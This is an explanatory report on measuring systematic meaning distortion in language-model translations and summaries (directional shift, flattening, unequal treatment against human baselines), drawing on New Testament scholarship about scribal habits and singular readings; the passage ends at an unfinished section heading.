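# Detecting systematic distortion when language models translate and summarize texts

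## What a systematic distortion is

A systematic distortion is a change of meaning that the task does not require and that recurs in a consistent direction across many of a language model's translations, summaries or rewrites. For example, a model might regularly strip the caution from research findings or soften angry letters. Many readers are exposed to such distortions, and they may never open the original text. Web browsers alone provide machine-made news summaries for millions of users, as Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. In this report, the source is the text given to the model, and a version is any translation, summary or rewriting of it by a model or a person.

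Suppose two summarizers, A and B, each summarize 100 research reports and change the meaning of ten. A weakens five claims (for example, by changing "reduces" to "may reduce") and strengthens five. B strengthens all ten. Both have an error rate of 10%, so a test that only counts errors would rank them equal, and A is no safer than B on any single report. But if an official reads all 100 summaries to judge how well a treatment works, A's errors will roughly cancel out, while B's will all push the official toward overconfidence. Each of B's changes could pass for an ordinary slip, so detecting the pattern requires recording the direction of the errors as well as their number.

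### How a model produces a version

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source, the instruction and what it has written so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. In *LLMbench*, Berry (2026) describes the result as a text that "could have been otherwise". He asked two models about an essay by Italo Calvino and inspected the 26th token of each answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash had assigned its token a probability of 11.76%, and GPT-4o had assigned its token 49.27%, so either model could have produced a different token there.

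A setting called temperature controls how far the sampler strays from the likeliest token. If the model's raw score for token *i* is $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high $T$ makes the probabilities more even. As $T$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score, so a temperature of zero should produce the same text every time.

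In practice it often doesn't. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates the randomness engineers introduce by sampling from randomness in the computing system, which persists at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) traces the second kind to rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the last digits of the result, and on a graphics chip that order depends on what else the chip is processing. In tests on four models, token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny variation can change which one the model picks.

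*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports how much the outputs of two small models varied when they received identical requests repeatedly. At temperature zero, gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and llama3.1-8b in about 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

Some of this variation is only in wording. But each token constrains the ones after it, so a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions, as *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a paper in the philosophy of language, points out. A summary that begins "The trial proved" will probably continue differently from one that begins "The trial hinted". A single version is therefore weak evidence about a model. A tendency is a property of all the versions the model would produce, so an auditor has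 to estimate it from many of them.

### Why every version changes its source

A 100-word summary of a 2,000-word article leaves out at least 95% of the words, and the summarizer has to choose which. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, observe that a text can have various valid summaries, each reflecting the summarizer's own reading. They define summarization bias as "the systematic distortion of information during the condensing process". The key word is "systematic", since all summarizing involves selection.

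Translators face a different constraint, because the words of two languages do not match one to one. Finnish has a single pronoun, *hän*, for "he" and "she", and Turkish *o* covers "it" as well. English has no exact equivalent, because "he" and "she" add information and "they" can blur whether the sentence concerns one person or several. A translator who writes "he" for one doctor of unstated sex more or less had to make an imperfect choice, but nothing in English requires writing "he" for every doctor and "she" for every nurse. *Translate With Care* (2025) examines gender bias in machine translation from six languages, including Finnish and Turkish.

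A fairer way to measure distortion is to compare how models and competent people change the claims they keep when they perform the same task on the same sources. The changes people make are the human baseline. Distance from the source is the wrong measure, because by that standard the best summary would be the full article. Counting hedging words ("may", "perhaps", "in some patients") can also mislead, because their number falls in almost any summary just because the summary is shorter.

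### Shift and directional tendency

Let *a* be some attribute that an auditor can score on a scale, such as certainty or hostility. The shift is the version's score minus the source's:

$$\text{shift} = a(\text{version}) - a(\text{source})$$

Averaging the shifts over many sources, and over repeated versions of each, gives the model's mean shift, $D_{\text{model}}$. Doing the same with versions that people wrote from the same sources gives $D_{\text{human}}$. The model has a directional tendency on attribute *a* when

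$$D_{\text{model}} - D_{\text{human}} \neq 0$$

by more than chance would explain. If people who summarize a set of medical papers raise certainty by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and a model raises it by 0.6, the tendency is +0.4.

If every altered claim moves by one point, A's mean shift over the 100 reports is zero and B's is +0.1. Whether B has a directional tendency, as defined here, still depends on how human summarizers would have handled those reports.

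Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for rewriting in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, then converted all the texts into embeddings, numerical representations that place texts of similar meaning near one another. The students' revisions shifted the embeddings a short way in varied directions, while the models' revisions shifted them much further and all in roughly the same direction.

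Word counts showed a similar gap. The students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%, whereas the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% when asked for a general revision. The models still cut pronouns by 31 to 56% when asked for only minimal edits, which that task does not seem to require. However, the students were revising their own work and had good reason to keep their own voice. A hired copyeditor might have changed more, so the gap between the models and a copyeditor might be smaller.

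People overstate findings too, so a human baseline is not a standard of correctness either. If human summarizers raise certainty by 0.6 points and a model does the same, the model has no directional tendency under this definition, but its readers still end up too confident. It is therefore worth reporting both the model's raw shift and its difference from the human baseline. The difference alone hides the overstatement, while the raw shift alone includes changes that anybody would make.

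### Flattening

An average can also conceal a strong pattern. Take three letters that score 2, 5 and 8 for hostility on a ten-point scale, and suppose that a model's summaries of them score 4, 5 and 6. The shifts are +2, 0 and −2, and their mean is zero. Yet the furious letter has become mildly irritable, and the friendly one has picked up an edge. This is flattening: the model pulls extreme sources toward the middle, and the upward and downward shifts cancel. A simple description of it is

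$$a(\text{version}) = m + k\,\bigl(a(\text{source}) - m\bigr)$$

where *m* is the middle toward which scores move and *k* is the fraction of the original distance that survives. In the example *m* is 5 and *k* is one third. A *k* of 1 means no flattening, and a *k* of 0 means that every version comes out the same. People flatten as well when they summarize, so here too the comparison is between the model's *k* and theirs.

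Abdulhai and colleagues report a result that resembles flattening and shows why the definition requires a source text. In a separate experiment, they asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. Among those who let the model write much of the text, the share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher than among people without access. But these essays had no source text, so nobody can compute a shift for any of them. Although access was assigned at random, participants chose how much to use the model. People with no firm opinion about money may have been readier to let it write the essay, which would produce some of the gap.

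### Unequal treatment

Sometimes the shift depends on whom or what the source is about. Suppose a model summarizes 50 reference letters for men and 50 for women, and an auditor scores each letter and summary for strength of praise. The letters about men lose 0.5 points on average and the letters about women lose 1.5. The difference of one point is unequal treatment:

$$D_{\text{women}} - D_{\text{men}} = -1.5 - (-0.5) = -1.0$$

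The overall mean shift is −1.0. If human summarizers also take off one point for both groups, then the model has no directional tendency on praise, even though it takes off three times as much for the women as for the men.

Finding such a difference does not explain it. If the model that flattens hostility receives one group of letters that all score 8 and another that all score 5, it will lower the first group by two points and leave the second unchanged, even though it responds only to how hostile the letters are.

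*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes a real case with a similar difficulty. It examines model-written summaries of debates in the European Parliament, where members speak many languages. The summaries represented speeches less faithfully when the speaker used a lower-resource language, meaning one that probably has little training text (the researchers used the number of Wikipedia articles as a proxy). The researchers had expected the translation method to matter, but this gap appeared with every method they used. They suggest that, with the official translations, some of the loss may have occurred before the text reached the model. Speakers of these languages are worse served wherever the loss occurs, but the remedy would depend on its source.

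### Random error and fabrication

A produces random error. Its shifts scatter in both directions and don't depend on any feature of the source. Averaging over more documents shrinks this error toward zero but does not shrink a directional tendency. Nor does it shrink flattening or unequal treatment, provided the auditor looks at extreme sources and at groups separately.

A fabrication is a statement in the translation or summary that nothing in the source supports. A checker can find one by comparing a single version with its source. A systematic distortion is a tendency across many versions, and it may involve no fabrication. Suppose a source reports that two trials found that a drug eased pain and three found no effect, and the summary mentions only the two positive trials. The summary is poor even though everything in it is true, and a model that makes the same selection for drug after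 drug is distorting systematically. A model can also fabricate without systematic distortion, for example by inventing dates and middle names that favour nobody. If its inventions always flatter the person described, it is both fabricating and distorting.

In *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025), human annotators and two automated systems identified many translations that were grammatical and faithful in meaning but still showed strong cultural or social bias. Ordinary errors may also lean in one direction. The same review found that singular pronouns for people were often translated as plurals. If the reverse error is rare, the translations consistently turn individuals into groups.

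### Terms from the study of manuscripts

Before printing, texts survived because people copied them by hand, and the copyists changed them. Philologists study how such texts descend from one another, and Studia Stemmatologica's *Parvum Lexicon Stemmatologicum* (2015) collects their terms. A witness is a surviving copy or version that gives evidence about a text; translations and paraphrases count as indirect witnesses. An exemplar is the manuscript a scribe copied from. Collation is comparing witnesses place by place and recording every difference. A variant is a wording in one witness that differs from others at the same place, and the term doesn't imply which came first.

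These scholars had a problem much like the auditor's. A copy might contain hundreds of small changes, most of them slips, and they wanted to know which ones reflected the scribe's habits or beliefs. Some kinds of change go mainly in one direction. According to the lexicon's entry *Copying of texts*, a familiar word is more likely to have replaced a rare one than the reverse. The entry also mentions a manuscript of the Roman author Petronius that has *Sathana* where the text should have *Athana*, a slip that reveals a Christian setting. Scholars have since built methods for measuring such habits in individual scribes.

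Philologists also needed a baseline, and it was often arbitrary. In a 1964 passage quoted in the University of Antwerp's entry *collation*, Ernest Colwell and Ernest Tune remarked that the word "variant" implies deviation from some norm, and that scholars of the Greek New Testament often picked the norm at random. Usually they had little choice, because the exemplar, the text the scribe had copied, was lost. Someone auditing a language model has the source text and, unlike a philologist, can have it translated or summarized again, 500 times if necessary.

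## How scholars measure a scribe's habits

Scholars of the Greek New Testament can seldom compare a copy with the manuscript it was copied from, so since the 1960s they have inferred scribes' habits from singular readings, which are wordings found in only one known manuscript. If several hundred manuscripts have "he went up to the old house" and one has "he went up to the house", its scribe probably dropped "old". A single slip like this means little, but a few hundred by the same scribe, sorted by kind, show which errors that scribe tended to make.

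B. F. Westcott and F. J. A. Hort, who published an influential Greek text in 1881, had earlier studied the same readings for a different reason. They prized two fourth-century manuscripts, Codex Sinaiticus and Codex Vaticanus. Each often had readings found in no other witness, and Westcott and Hort wanted to know which of these might preserve the author's words. *Colwell’s Reversal of Westcott and Hort on Singular Readings* (2016) points out that Ernest Colwell had the opposite aim. He was looking for wordings that he could safely credit to the scribe, and his method rests "on the assumption that these readings are the creation of the scribe".

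### From a manuscript to a profile

Scholars start from a collation, a record of where manuscripts differ. They take it from the apparatus of printed editions, the lists of variants that editors set beneath the text, rather than compare thousands of manuscripts by hand for each new study. Wilson (2011), in *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts*, combined seven of these apparatuses, which together draw on more than 3,000 Greek New Testament manuscripts, over half of the total.

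The next step is to keep only the singular readings, those found in no other manuscript. This is easy to get wrong. Some readings that Peter Head counted as singular in a 1990 study turned out to have support elsewhere. In his later article, *The Habits of New Testament Copyists* (2004), he counted a reading as singular only if it appeared in none of four named editions.

Some candidates are too doubtful to use. P52, a scrap of John's Gospel that scholars usually date to the early second century, is torn where the phrase "for this" should occur a second time in one verse. Its editor argued that the scribe must have left the phrase out, because the line would have been too long with it. Head listed such omissions separately and accepted them only where later scholars had confirmed the editor's reconstruction.

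Scholars must also decide which spelling differences to count. Several Greek vowels had come to sound alike, and scribes often swapped them, but these swaps reflect pronunciation more than how a scribe treated a text. Wilson excluded the common swaps but kept nonsense words and slips that someone later corrected. James Royse, whose study of six papyri appears below, left nonsense words and corrected slips out of his main count. Totals from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

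The scholar then sorts what remains by kind. With invented English examples, the main kinds look like this:

| Kind of change | Other witnesses | This manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | the king's messenger | the king's messinger |
| Omission | the old king spoke | the king spoke |
| Addition | the king spoke | the king spoke again |
| Substitution | the king spoke | the king replied |
| Word order | then the king spoke | the king then spoke |

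A change of any of these kinds can also be a harmonization, which makes one passage more like another, either a sentence nearby or a parallel account in a different book. A scribe who adds phrases from Matthew's version of the Lord's Prayer to Luke's shorter one has made both an addition and a harmonization.

Last comes the comparison of counts. For *O* omissions and *A* additions, the simplest measure is

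$$\text{omission share} = \frac{O}{O + A}$$

An omission share of 50% means the scribe made as many omissions as additions. It helps to count words as well as changes, because a scribe who drops one nine-word clause and adds nine single words has an omission share of only 10%, yet the copy is as long as its exemplar.

### What the counts showed

Colwell's 1965 study covered three early papyri of the Gospels, P45, P66 and P75. According to Wilson, he counted 1,014 singular readings, excluding common vowel swaps, and the three scribes differed greatly. In Head's summary, the scribe of P66 was sloppy. He copied syllable by syllable and produced many nonsense words, though someone checked the work. The scribe of P75 copied letter by letter and aimed at accuracy. The scribe of P45 copied whole phrases at a time, cared about conveying the sense, and liked to be brief.

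In a 1981 dissertation and a later book, Royse (2010) extended the method to the six most extensive early New Testament papyri, adding P46, P47 and P72 to Colwell's three. Head reports that the scribe of P46 confused similar sounds and abbreviations, while the scribe of P47 tended to improve the grammar. The scribe of P72 tended to omit single words and, Royse thought, had an interest in the deity of Christ. But all six scribes shortened the text. The dissertation counted 337 omissions and 130 additions, so 72% of these changes were omissions.

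Head looked for the same tendency in 13 fragmentary papyri of John that nobody had studied in this way. Three had no singular readings. In the rest, Head found 13 singular spellings and four changes of word order. The scribes had omitted 17 words and added two, both in one late bilingual manuscript. The sample is very small, and nine of the 17 omitted words came from a single omission that somebody later corrected. The result agrees with Royse's but would be weak evidence on its own.

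Wilson did not restrict himself to a few scribes. He gathered about 4,200 singular readings from 33 chapters, more than a tenth of the New Testament. They included 1,712 omissions and 1,088 additions, so omissions made up 61% of the two combined. That share was above half in every part of the New Testament, from 57% in Mark to 68% in Luke. Later scribes also omitted more than they added, though by a smaller margin. Royse had expected them to behave differently.

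A few eccentric manuscripts can supply much of the evidence in a pooled sample. In Mark 2, two manuscripts known for their unusual texts, Codex Bezae and Codex Washingtonianus, account for 58 of the 216 singular readings that Wilson examined. But papyri, later parchment books and the lectionaries used in church services all showed the same tendency, so the overall result does not seem to depend on one or two odd manuscripts.

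Wilson also broke the changes down by length. The last column below counts omissions that a skip of the eye could explain. When two nearby words or phrases begin or end alike, a scribe who looks back at the exemplar can land on the wrong one and leave out the text between them.

| Length of change | Additions | Omissions | Omissions with a possible eye-skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 769 | 1,143 | 305 |
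| 2 words | 167 | 246 | 101 |
| 3–7 words | 122 | 230 | 131 |
| 8 or more words | 30 | 93 | 69 |
| All | 1,088 | 1,712 | 606 |

Two thirds of the omissions are of a single word. Eye-skip could explain about a quarter of these, and about three quarters of the omissions of eight words or more. Both eye-skip figures are probably too high, because Greek words share a small stock of endings, so some of the matches must be coincidence.

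### The dispute over the shorter reading

These counts undermine one of the oldest rules in the field. When manuscripts disagree over whether a word belongs in the text, editors have traditionally leaned toward the version without it. Johann Jakob Griesbach placed this rule, still known as *lectio brevior potior*, first among the 15 he drew up in 1796. He justified it by claiming that "scribes were much more prone to add than to omit". In *Simply Come Copying*, Farnes (2019) repeats Edward Hobbs's joke that an editor who always follows the shorter reading will, given enough variants, end up with no text. Farnes also recounts Royse's objection that Griesbach had not cited a single manuscript reading to support his claim about scribes.

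If scribes omitted more often than they added, the longer of two wordings is more likely to be the original. For an editor who knows only which wording is longer, Wilson's totals put the odds at about 61 to 39. Royse therefore proposed that editors prefer the longer reading instead of the shorter one.

Defenders of the old rule reply that its critics have attacked a crude version of it. Griesbach listed exceptions, telling editors to prefer the longer reading where an eye-skip could explain the omission, or where the missing text was so minor that a scribe would hardly notice its absence. Moisés Silva and Dirk Jongkind both made this point against Royse, and Jongkind observed that most of the omissions Royse had found fell under the exceptions. Wilson answers that omissions of one or two words make up 81% of his total, too large a share to treat as an exception.

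Wilson's own figures allow a closer test. Among changes of two or more words, excluding every omission that an eye-skip could explain, there are 268 omissions and 319 additions, or 274 additions without the passages that a scribe accidentally wrote twice. The defenders are therefore right that the excess of omissions disappears outside Griesbach's exceptions. But these figures give his rule little support. Even with the higher count, only 54% of the changes are additions, which is far from "much more prone to add", and the rule in this form doesn't apply to the one-word changes that editors face most often.

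The counts have had little effect on editing. Wilson quotes Barbara Aland, one of the editors of the standard Nestle-Aland text, who wrote in 1990 that the criteria for choosing between readings "have not changed and will not change". He adds that a Greek New Testament published by the Society of Biblical Literature in 2010 is even shorter than the Nestle-Aland edition he used. Wilson's 2026 book, which has the same title as his article, expands the evidence to more than 10,000 readings. According to David Alan Black's endorsement, Wilson calls the shorter-reading rule "false" in the book.

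The text grew over the centuries, which counts against the critics, because it should have shrunk if scribes kept losing words. Burks (2019), in a review of *Simply Come Copying*, quotes Farnes asking how this growth came about. Wilson attributes much of it to correctors, who checked finished copies and altered them. Correctors strongly favoured a fuller and smoother text, whereas the scribes' omissions tended to make it terser. A finished manuscript can therefore contain two sets of habits with opposite effects.

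### Objections to relying on singular readings

All of this assumes that a singular reading originated with the scribe who wrote the manuscript, but he may have copied it faithfully from an exemplar that is now lost. Royse acknowledged this, and scholars who use his method sometimes speak of a "complex scribe", meaning the actual scribe together with the predecessors whose peculiarities he passed on. Royse still concluded that "most of the singulars should, without doubt, be attributed to this person", meaning the actual scribe. This was a reasonable guess, but he couldn't check it without the exemplars.

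A singular reading may occasionally be the author's own wording. In Revelation 5:9, every Greek witness except Codex Alexandrinus has the word "us" in the line about Christ purchasing people for God. The current Nestle-Aland text follows Alexandrinus and leaves the word out. A 2017 blog post, *Tregelles and Tyndale House contra mundum*, argues for restoring it, partly because the gap in Alexandrinus falls at the foot of a column. A scribe moving to the top of the next column could easily have lost his place and dropped the word.

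Whether a reading is singular also depends on which manuscripts have survived. Suppose a scribe makes five copies of an exemplar that contains an odd phrase. If four are lost, the phrase becomes singular in the fifth, and a scholar will attribute it to the scribe who merely copied it. Counts of singular readings also depend on what editions report. Wilson found that nonsense made up about 20% of singular readings in some chapters and 35% in others, and he thinks this may be partly because several of the older editions seldom reported nonsense. He estimates that the figure for the Gospels and Acts would be closer to 30% with fuller reporting.

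Barbara Aland objected that a study of singular readings "considers only a limited part of the papyrus". The part left out may contain a scribe's most frequent habits, because common mistakes are the ones that other scribes are most likely to make too. If a scribe drops "and" 50 times and the comparison includes thousands of manuscripts, other scribes will have dropped it at many of the same places. Those omissions will not count as singular, and the method will miss more of them as more manuscripts are added.

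Aland preferred to compare a papyrus with the Nestle-Aland text and examine every difference. Wilson grants that this can help with individual scribes, especially when a fragment has only a few singular readings. Each approach has a bias, but he considers Aland's unsuitable for deciding whether scribes lengthened or shortened texts. The editors of the Nestle-Aland text favoured shorter readings and relied heavily on manuscripts that omit a great deal, so a scribe who copied a longer exemplar perfectly would appear to have added words. Her method also includes more differences that the scribe inherited.

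Wilson tested one version of the worry about unrepresentative evidence. Editors also traditionally prefer the harder reading, on the theory that scribes smoothed out difficulties. But of 2,279 singular readings in 11 chapters, only eight made the sense easier. A defender of the rule could reply that later scribes would have copied the successful improvements, so these would no longer be singular. Wilson therefore classified 750 readings found in only two or three manuscripts, and four made the sense easier, about the same tiny proportion. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because an improvement that caught on would appear in dozens or hundreds of manuscripts.

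### Testing the method on copies with known exemplars

Royse had pointed to a better test, which is to compare a copy directly with its exemplar. A few exemplars survive alongside copies made from them, so scholars can see exactly what the scribe changed. Editors had tended to ignore such copies because they contribute nothing to reconstructing the original text. In *Scribal Habits in Selected New Testament Manuscripts*, Alan Taylor Farnes (2018) identified 22 New Testament manuscripts with known surviving exemplars and studied a selection of them.

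To show that one manuscript is a direct copy of another, Farnes asks six questions:

1. Do the two texts agree to a high degree?
2. Do they share readings found nowhere else?
3. Is one demonstrably older?
4. Does the copy go wrong where the supposed exemplar is damaged or faded?
5. Does the copyist stumble over corrections in the exemplar?
6. Do the pages match in layout, for instance in their line and column breaks?

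In *A Fresh Approach to New Testament Scribal Habits*, Farnes calls positive answers to the last three questions almost irrefutable evidence. Without physical evidence, two closely related manuscripts may be siblings. Scholars long thought the fifteenth-century manuscript 2886 was copied from manuscript 205, until Alison Welsby argued that 205 was copied from 2886. Farnes found no physical sign of direct copying in either direction and concluded that both probably descend from a lost exemplar.

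Farnes's clearest cases show very careful copying. Codex Claromontanus, a fifth-century manuscript of Paul's letters in Greek and Latin, has two surviving copies, one from the ninth century and one from the tenth. In the Greek passages he tested, neither copy adds or omits a single word. The scribes seem to have known little Greek. They reproduced what they saw, and their errors were often not Greek words. They knew Latin, and in the Latin text they lost some words and repeatedly changed the old wording to match the Vulgate, the standard Latin Bible. The same scribes could have quite different habits depending on how well they understood the text.

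The other clear case is Camillus Venetus, a sixteenth-century scribe. Over more than 4,000 words of a manuscript of John with commentary, he added one word and omitted seven. Counting every kind of change, he made 2.22 per thousand words, the lowest rate of any scribe in Farnes's study or Royse's.

Some of the scribes Farnes examined omitted more words than they added, and the rest omitted and added equal numbers. He considers this enough to reject the old preference for the shorter reading but not enough to establish Royse's preference for the longer one, and he advises editors to disregard length. The totals are so small that one word added and seven omitted could easily have been three added and five omitted.

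Farnes then estimated the same scribes' habits from singular readings alone. He puts the accuracy of this method at 93% at best and 40% at worst. For Venetus, it gave an error rate less than half the true one. In Burks's summary, singular readings show the general trend, but direct copies reveal a scribe's habits more precisely.

This sample may not represent scribes in general. Its earliest direct copy dates from the ninth century, hundreds of years after Royse's papyri, and the error rates in the two studies fell over time. Burks complains that Farnes does not explain how he chose his test passages. The procedure for finding direct copies may also favour careful scribes, since it begins by looking for close agreement. A direct copy by someone who paraphrased as freely as the scribe of P45 might go unrecognized.

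Even when scholars know which manuscript a scribe copied from, they can't always tell who was responsible for a change. Two scribes with different habits worked on the ninth-century copy of Claromontanus, yet both usually followed the same corrector of Claromontanus, and both ignored corrections in its margins. Farnes infers that a patron had told them how to treat the text, so their shared practice may not reflect either scribe's own habits.

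Farnes's comparison can show how many of a scribe's changes the method misses, but not how often it attributes a predecessor's change to the scribe. This is because no reading a scribe inherited from the exemplar can be singular while the exemplar survives among the witnesses. In *The Gospel of Matthew in a Sixth-Century Manuscript Family*, Elijah Hixson (2018) found a way to test for this second kind of error by studying three luxury copies of Matthew that all descend directly from one lost exemplar.

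Hixson reconstructed the exemplar from its three copies. Where all three survive and two agree against the third, the third scribe has probably made a change. Where only two survive and they differ, he relied on what he had learned about the scribes elsewhere, such as that one rarely changed anything and another often changed Matthew to match Mark. This could make that last scribe look a little more prone to harmonizing than he was. Hixson then analysed each manuscript as if the other two did not exist, so that peculiarities of the exemplar counted as singular readings, as they would for most early manuscripts. Finally, he compared the resulting profiles with the changes the scribes had actually made.

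The profiles based on unique readings wrongly attributed to the scribes a tendency to add words and to adjust Matthew toward Luke. Both tendencies came from the exemplar, and none of the three scribes had a distinct habit of doing either. Hixson reports in his blog post *New Contributor* (2018) that about two thirds of the unique readings were inherited, and that about two thirds of the changes the scribes did make were not unique. If those fractions are right, the number of unique readings roughly equaled the number of real changes, so a scholar who compared only the totals would not have noticed that most of the unique readings were inherited.

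Hixson would keep the method. Several of the changes he found were not singular because they brought the text into line with what became the majority wording, and he expects this to have happened less in the early papyri that Colwell and Royse studied. He also thinks that singular readings reveal tendencies, as long as scholars attribute them to the manuscript and not to its scribe.

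## When a pattern of changes shows a purpose

A scribe can drop a small word or make Luke agree with Mark simply out of tiredness or familiarity. Scholars have often made the stronger claim that a copyist or translator changed a text to serve a belief. Three disputes over biblical texts show how much evidence that claim needs.

### The Jews in Codex Bezae

Codex Bezae, a fifth-century manuscript of the Gospels and Acts in Greek and Latin, has an unusual text of Acts. *The «Long» and the «Short» Texts of Acts* compares its Greek with that of Codex Vaticanus and finds differences affecting 3,642 words, more than a quarter of the text compared. Bezae's version is also 6.6% longer. In 1966 Eldon Jay Epp argued that many of these differences make the Jews look worse. The New Testament scholar Bart Ehrman estimates that about 40% of the manuscript's variant readings in Acts do this.

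In Acts 3:17, Peter speaks to a crowd in Jerusalem about the death of Jesus. Most manuscripts have "I know that you acted in ignorance". Bezae has, roughly, "we know that you did evil in ignorance", with extra stress on "you". Jenny Heimerdinger explains that Epp took "we" to mean the Christians, as opposed to the Jews, and thought that "evil" emphasized the crowd's guilt. He saw "calculated anti-Judaic sentiment" in the combination.

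C. K. Barrett replied in 1979 that Bezae heightens features already present in Acts. Two verses earlier, in every version, Peter tells the same crowd that they killed "the author of life". The heightening also extends beyond passages about Jews. According to the website Bible Researcher, the classicist T. E. Page collected examples from the "Western" text, the group of witnesses to which Bezae belongs. In these, the wording is more emphatic, Jesus has grander titles, and the Spirit inspires more of what people say and do.

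Barrett's objection makes the 40% hard to interpret. Suppose that 40 of the 100 scenes in a book show Jews opposing the apostles, and that a scribe with no feelings about Jews sharpens half the scenes of each kind. He will sharpen 20 of the 40 and 30 of the other 60, so 40% of his changes will look anti-Jewish. If he had sharpened 30 of the 40 and only 10 of the 60, the difference would need explaining. It is more useful to compare the rates of change in the two kinds of scene, which can't be worked out from a percentage of the changes alone.

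Heimerdinger raises a different objection, that Epp assumed Bezae's text was the later one. If Bezae's wording came first, someone removed "evil" from Peter's speech, and the tendency that needs explaining is a softening in the other manuscripts.

### Doctrine or a slip of the pen

Ehrman's *The Orthodox Corruption of Scripture* (1993) drew on all the surviving witnesses instead of a single manuscript. Christians of the second and third centuries disagreed about whether Jesus was human, divine or both, and Ehrman argues that scribes altered New Testament passages to keep opponents from using them. Of the hundreds of thousands of variants, he attributes several hundred to these disputes and says that they all lean toward the views that later became orthodox. Hort had earlier seen "no signs of deliberate falsification of the text for dogmatic purposes", apart from the work of the second-century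 heretic Marcion.

One of Ehrman's examples is the voice from heaven at Jesus's baptism in Luke 3:22. Most manuscripts have "You are my Son, whom I love", but a few witnesses, including Codex Bezae, have "today I have begotten you". Ehrman thinks scribes replaced the rarer wording because it would have suited the adoptionists. Wisconsin Lutheran Seminary's review of *The Orthodox Corruption of Scripture* explains that adoptionists believed Jesus was a righteous man whom God adopted, usually at his baptism. But Mark's account of the baptism has the majority wording, so a scribe who was only harmonizing Luke with Mark would have made the same change.

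In nearly all manuscripts of Hebrews 2:9, Jesus dies for everyone "by the grace of God". Three Greek manuscripts, none earlier than the tenth century, have "apart from God" instead. Ehrman believes that Hebrews originally read "apart from God" and that scribes objected to the phrase because it suited Christians who thought the divine Christ had left the man Jesus before he died. The reading also has earlier support. One of the three manuscripts descends from a good early one, and Ehrman points out that Origen, writing in the third century, knew the reading from most of the copies of his day.

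Wallace (2006), in *The Gospel According to Bart*, gives two simpler explanations, both from Ehrman's teacher, Bruce Metzger. The Greek phrases *chariti theou* ("by the grace of God") and *chōris theou* ("apart from God") looked much alike in the capitals and abbreviations of early manuscripts, so an inattentive scribe could have misread one as the other. Alternatively, "apart from God" may have begun as a marginal note. The previous verse quotes a psalm in which God puts everything under Christ's control, and Paul, quoting the same psalm elsewhere, remarks that "everything" does not include God. A reader could have written the phrase in the margin to make Paul's point, and the next scribe could have mistaken it for a correction to verse 9.

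Ehrman replies that such a note belonged beside verse 8. He also argues that scribes tend to replace unusual words with common ones, and *chōris* is the less common of the two words in the New Testament. Wallace answers that one misplaced note in an ancestor manuscript would be enough. He adds that *chōris* is hardly unusual, since it occurs 41 times in the New Testament and, within Hebrews, almost twice as often as the word for grace.

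But the phrases are similar enough that if the author wrote "apart from God", a tired scribe could also have misread it as "by the grace of God", without any thought of doctrine. Ehrman therefore has to show both that "apart from God" came first and that the change was more than a misreading. Günther Zuntz, whom Wallace respects as a sober judge, also thought "apart from God" was original, but his view supports only the first claim.

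*Review of Bart Ehrman, Misquoting Jesus* (2005) makes a related complaint about the popular book in which Ehrman presented his case. For many types of change, Ehrman gives only a few examples, presumably his best, so if several of them are wrong, that type of change may hardly exist. A few mistakes matter less in a collection of several hundred variants than in a category with only three.

### God's eyes in Greek

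The Septuagint is the Greek translation of the Hebrew Bible, begun in Egypt in the third century BCE. The Hebrew text often describes God in human terms, with eyes, arms, anger and regret. Charles Fritsch argued in a 1943 dissertation that the translators of the Pentateuch, the first five books, had avoided such descriptions out of reverence. One of his examples was the Hebrew idiom "in the eyes of the Lord", which they translated with the Greek for "before the Lord". Fritsch granted that the idiom had lost its literal meaning in Hebrew, but he still counted the omission of "eyes" as evidence.

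Harry Orlinsky argued that the Septuagint's translators often gave literal translations of phrases that describe God in human terms. According to *The Treatment of Anthropomorphisms, Anthropopathisms and Verbs Describing God in the Septuagint* (Kershenbaum, 2007), Orlinsky's school searched a whole biblical book for such phrases and compared each one with its translation. This method includes cases that a search for striking changes would miss, such as Exodus 6:6, where the Greek keeps God's "arm". Fritsch himself had admitted that most such phrases in the Pentateuch were translated literally and that the avoidances were "disappointingly few". Orlinsky and his students attributed most of the exceptions to Greek style or to a different Hebrew text.

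Neither man tested the example about eyes by checking how the same translators treated the eyes of human beings. Mikhail Seleznev did so in a chapter of *Die Septuaginta*, edited by Meiser, Geiger and colleagues (2018). The idiom occurs about 80 times in the Pentateuch, and the translators never rendered it literally, whether the eyes were God's or a human being's. Fritsch's example therefore fails, because the translators were following Greek usage.

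In Samuel and Kings, however, Seleznev found a real difference. These are his counts for the sections of Codex Vaticanus that best preserve the original Greek translation:

| Translation of "in the eyes of" | God's eyes | Human eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1 | 22 |
| Not literal | 21 | 11 |

The translators avoided the literal phrase in 95% of the references to God and 33% of the references to people. Seleznev used Fisher's exact test to calculate the probability of a gap at least this large if the choice of phrase had nothing to do with whose eyes they were. The probability was about three in a million.

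That figure probably overstates the case. Many of the references to God come from a single formula, that some king did evil (or right) in the Lord's eyes. A translator who chose a Greek equivalent for it once and reused it would produce many matching entries, which the test counts as separate choices. But the difference also appears within one verse, 1 Samuel 26:24, which does not contain the formula. David tells Saul that Saul's life was precious "in my eyes" and hopes that his own will be precious "in the eyes of the Lord". The Greek keeps "in my eyes" for David but has "before the Lord" for God.

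### Tests for a claim of purpose

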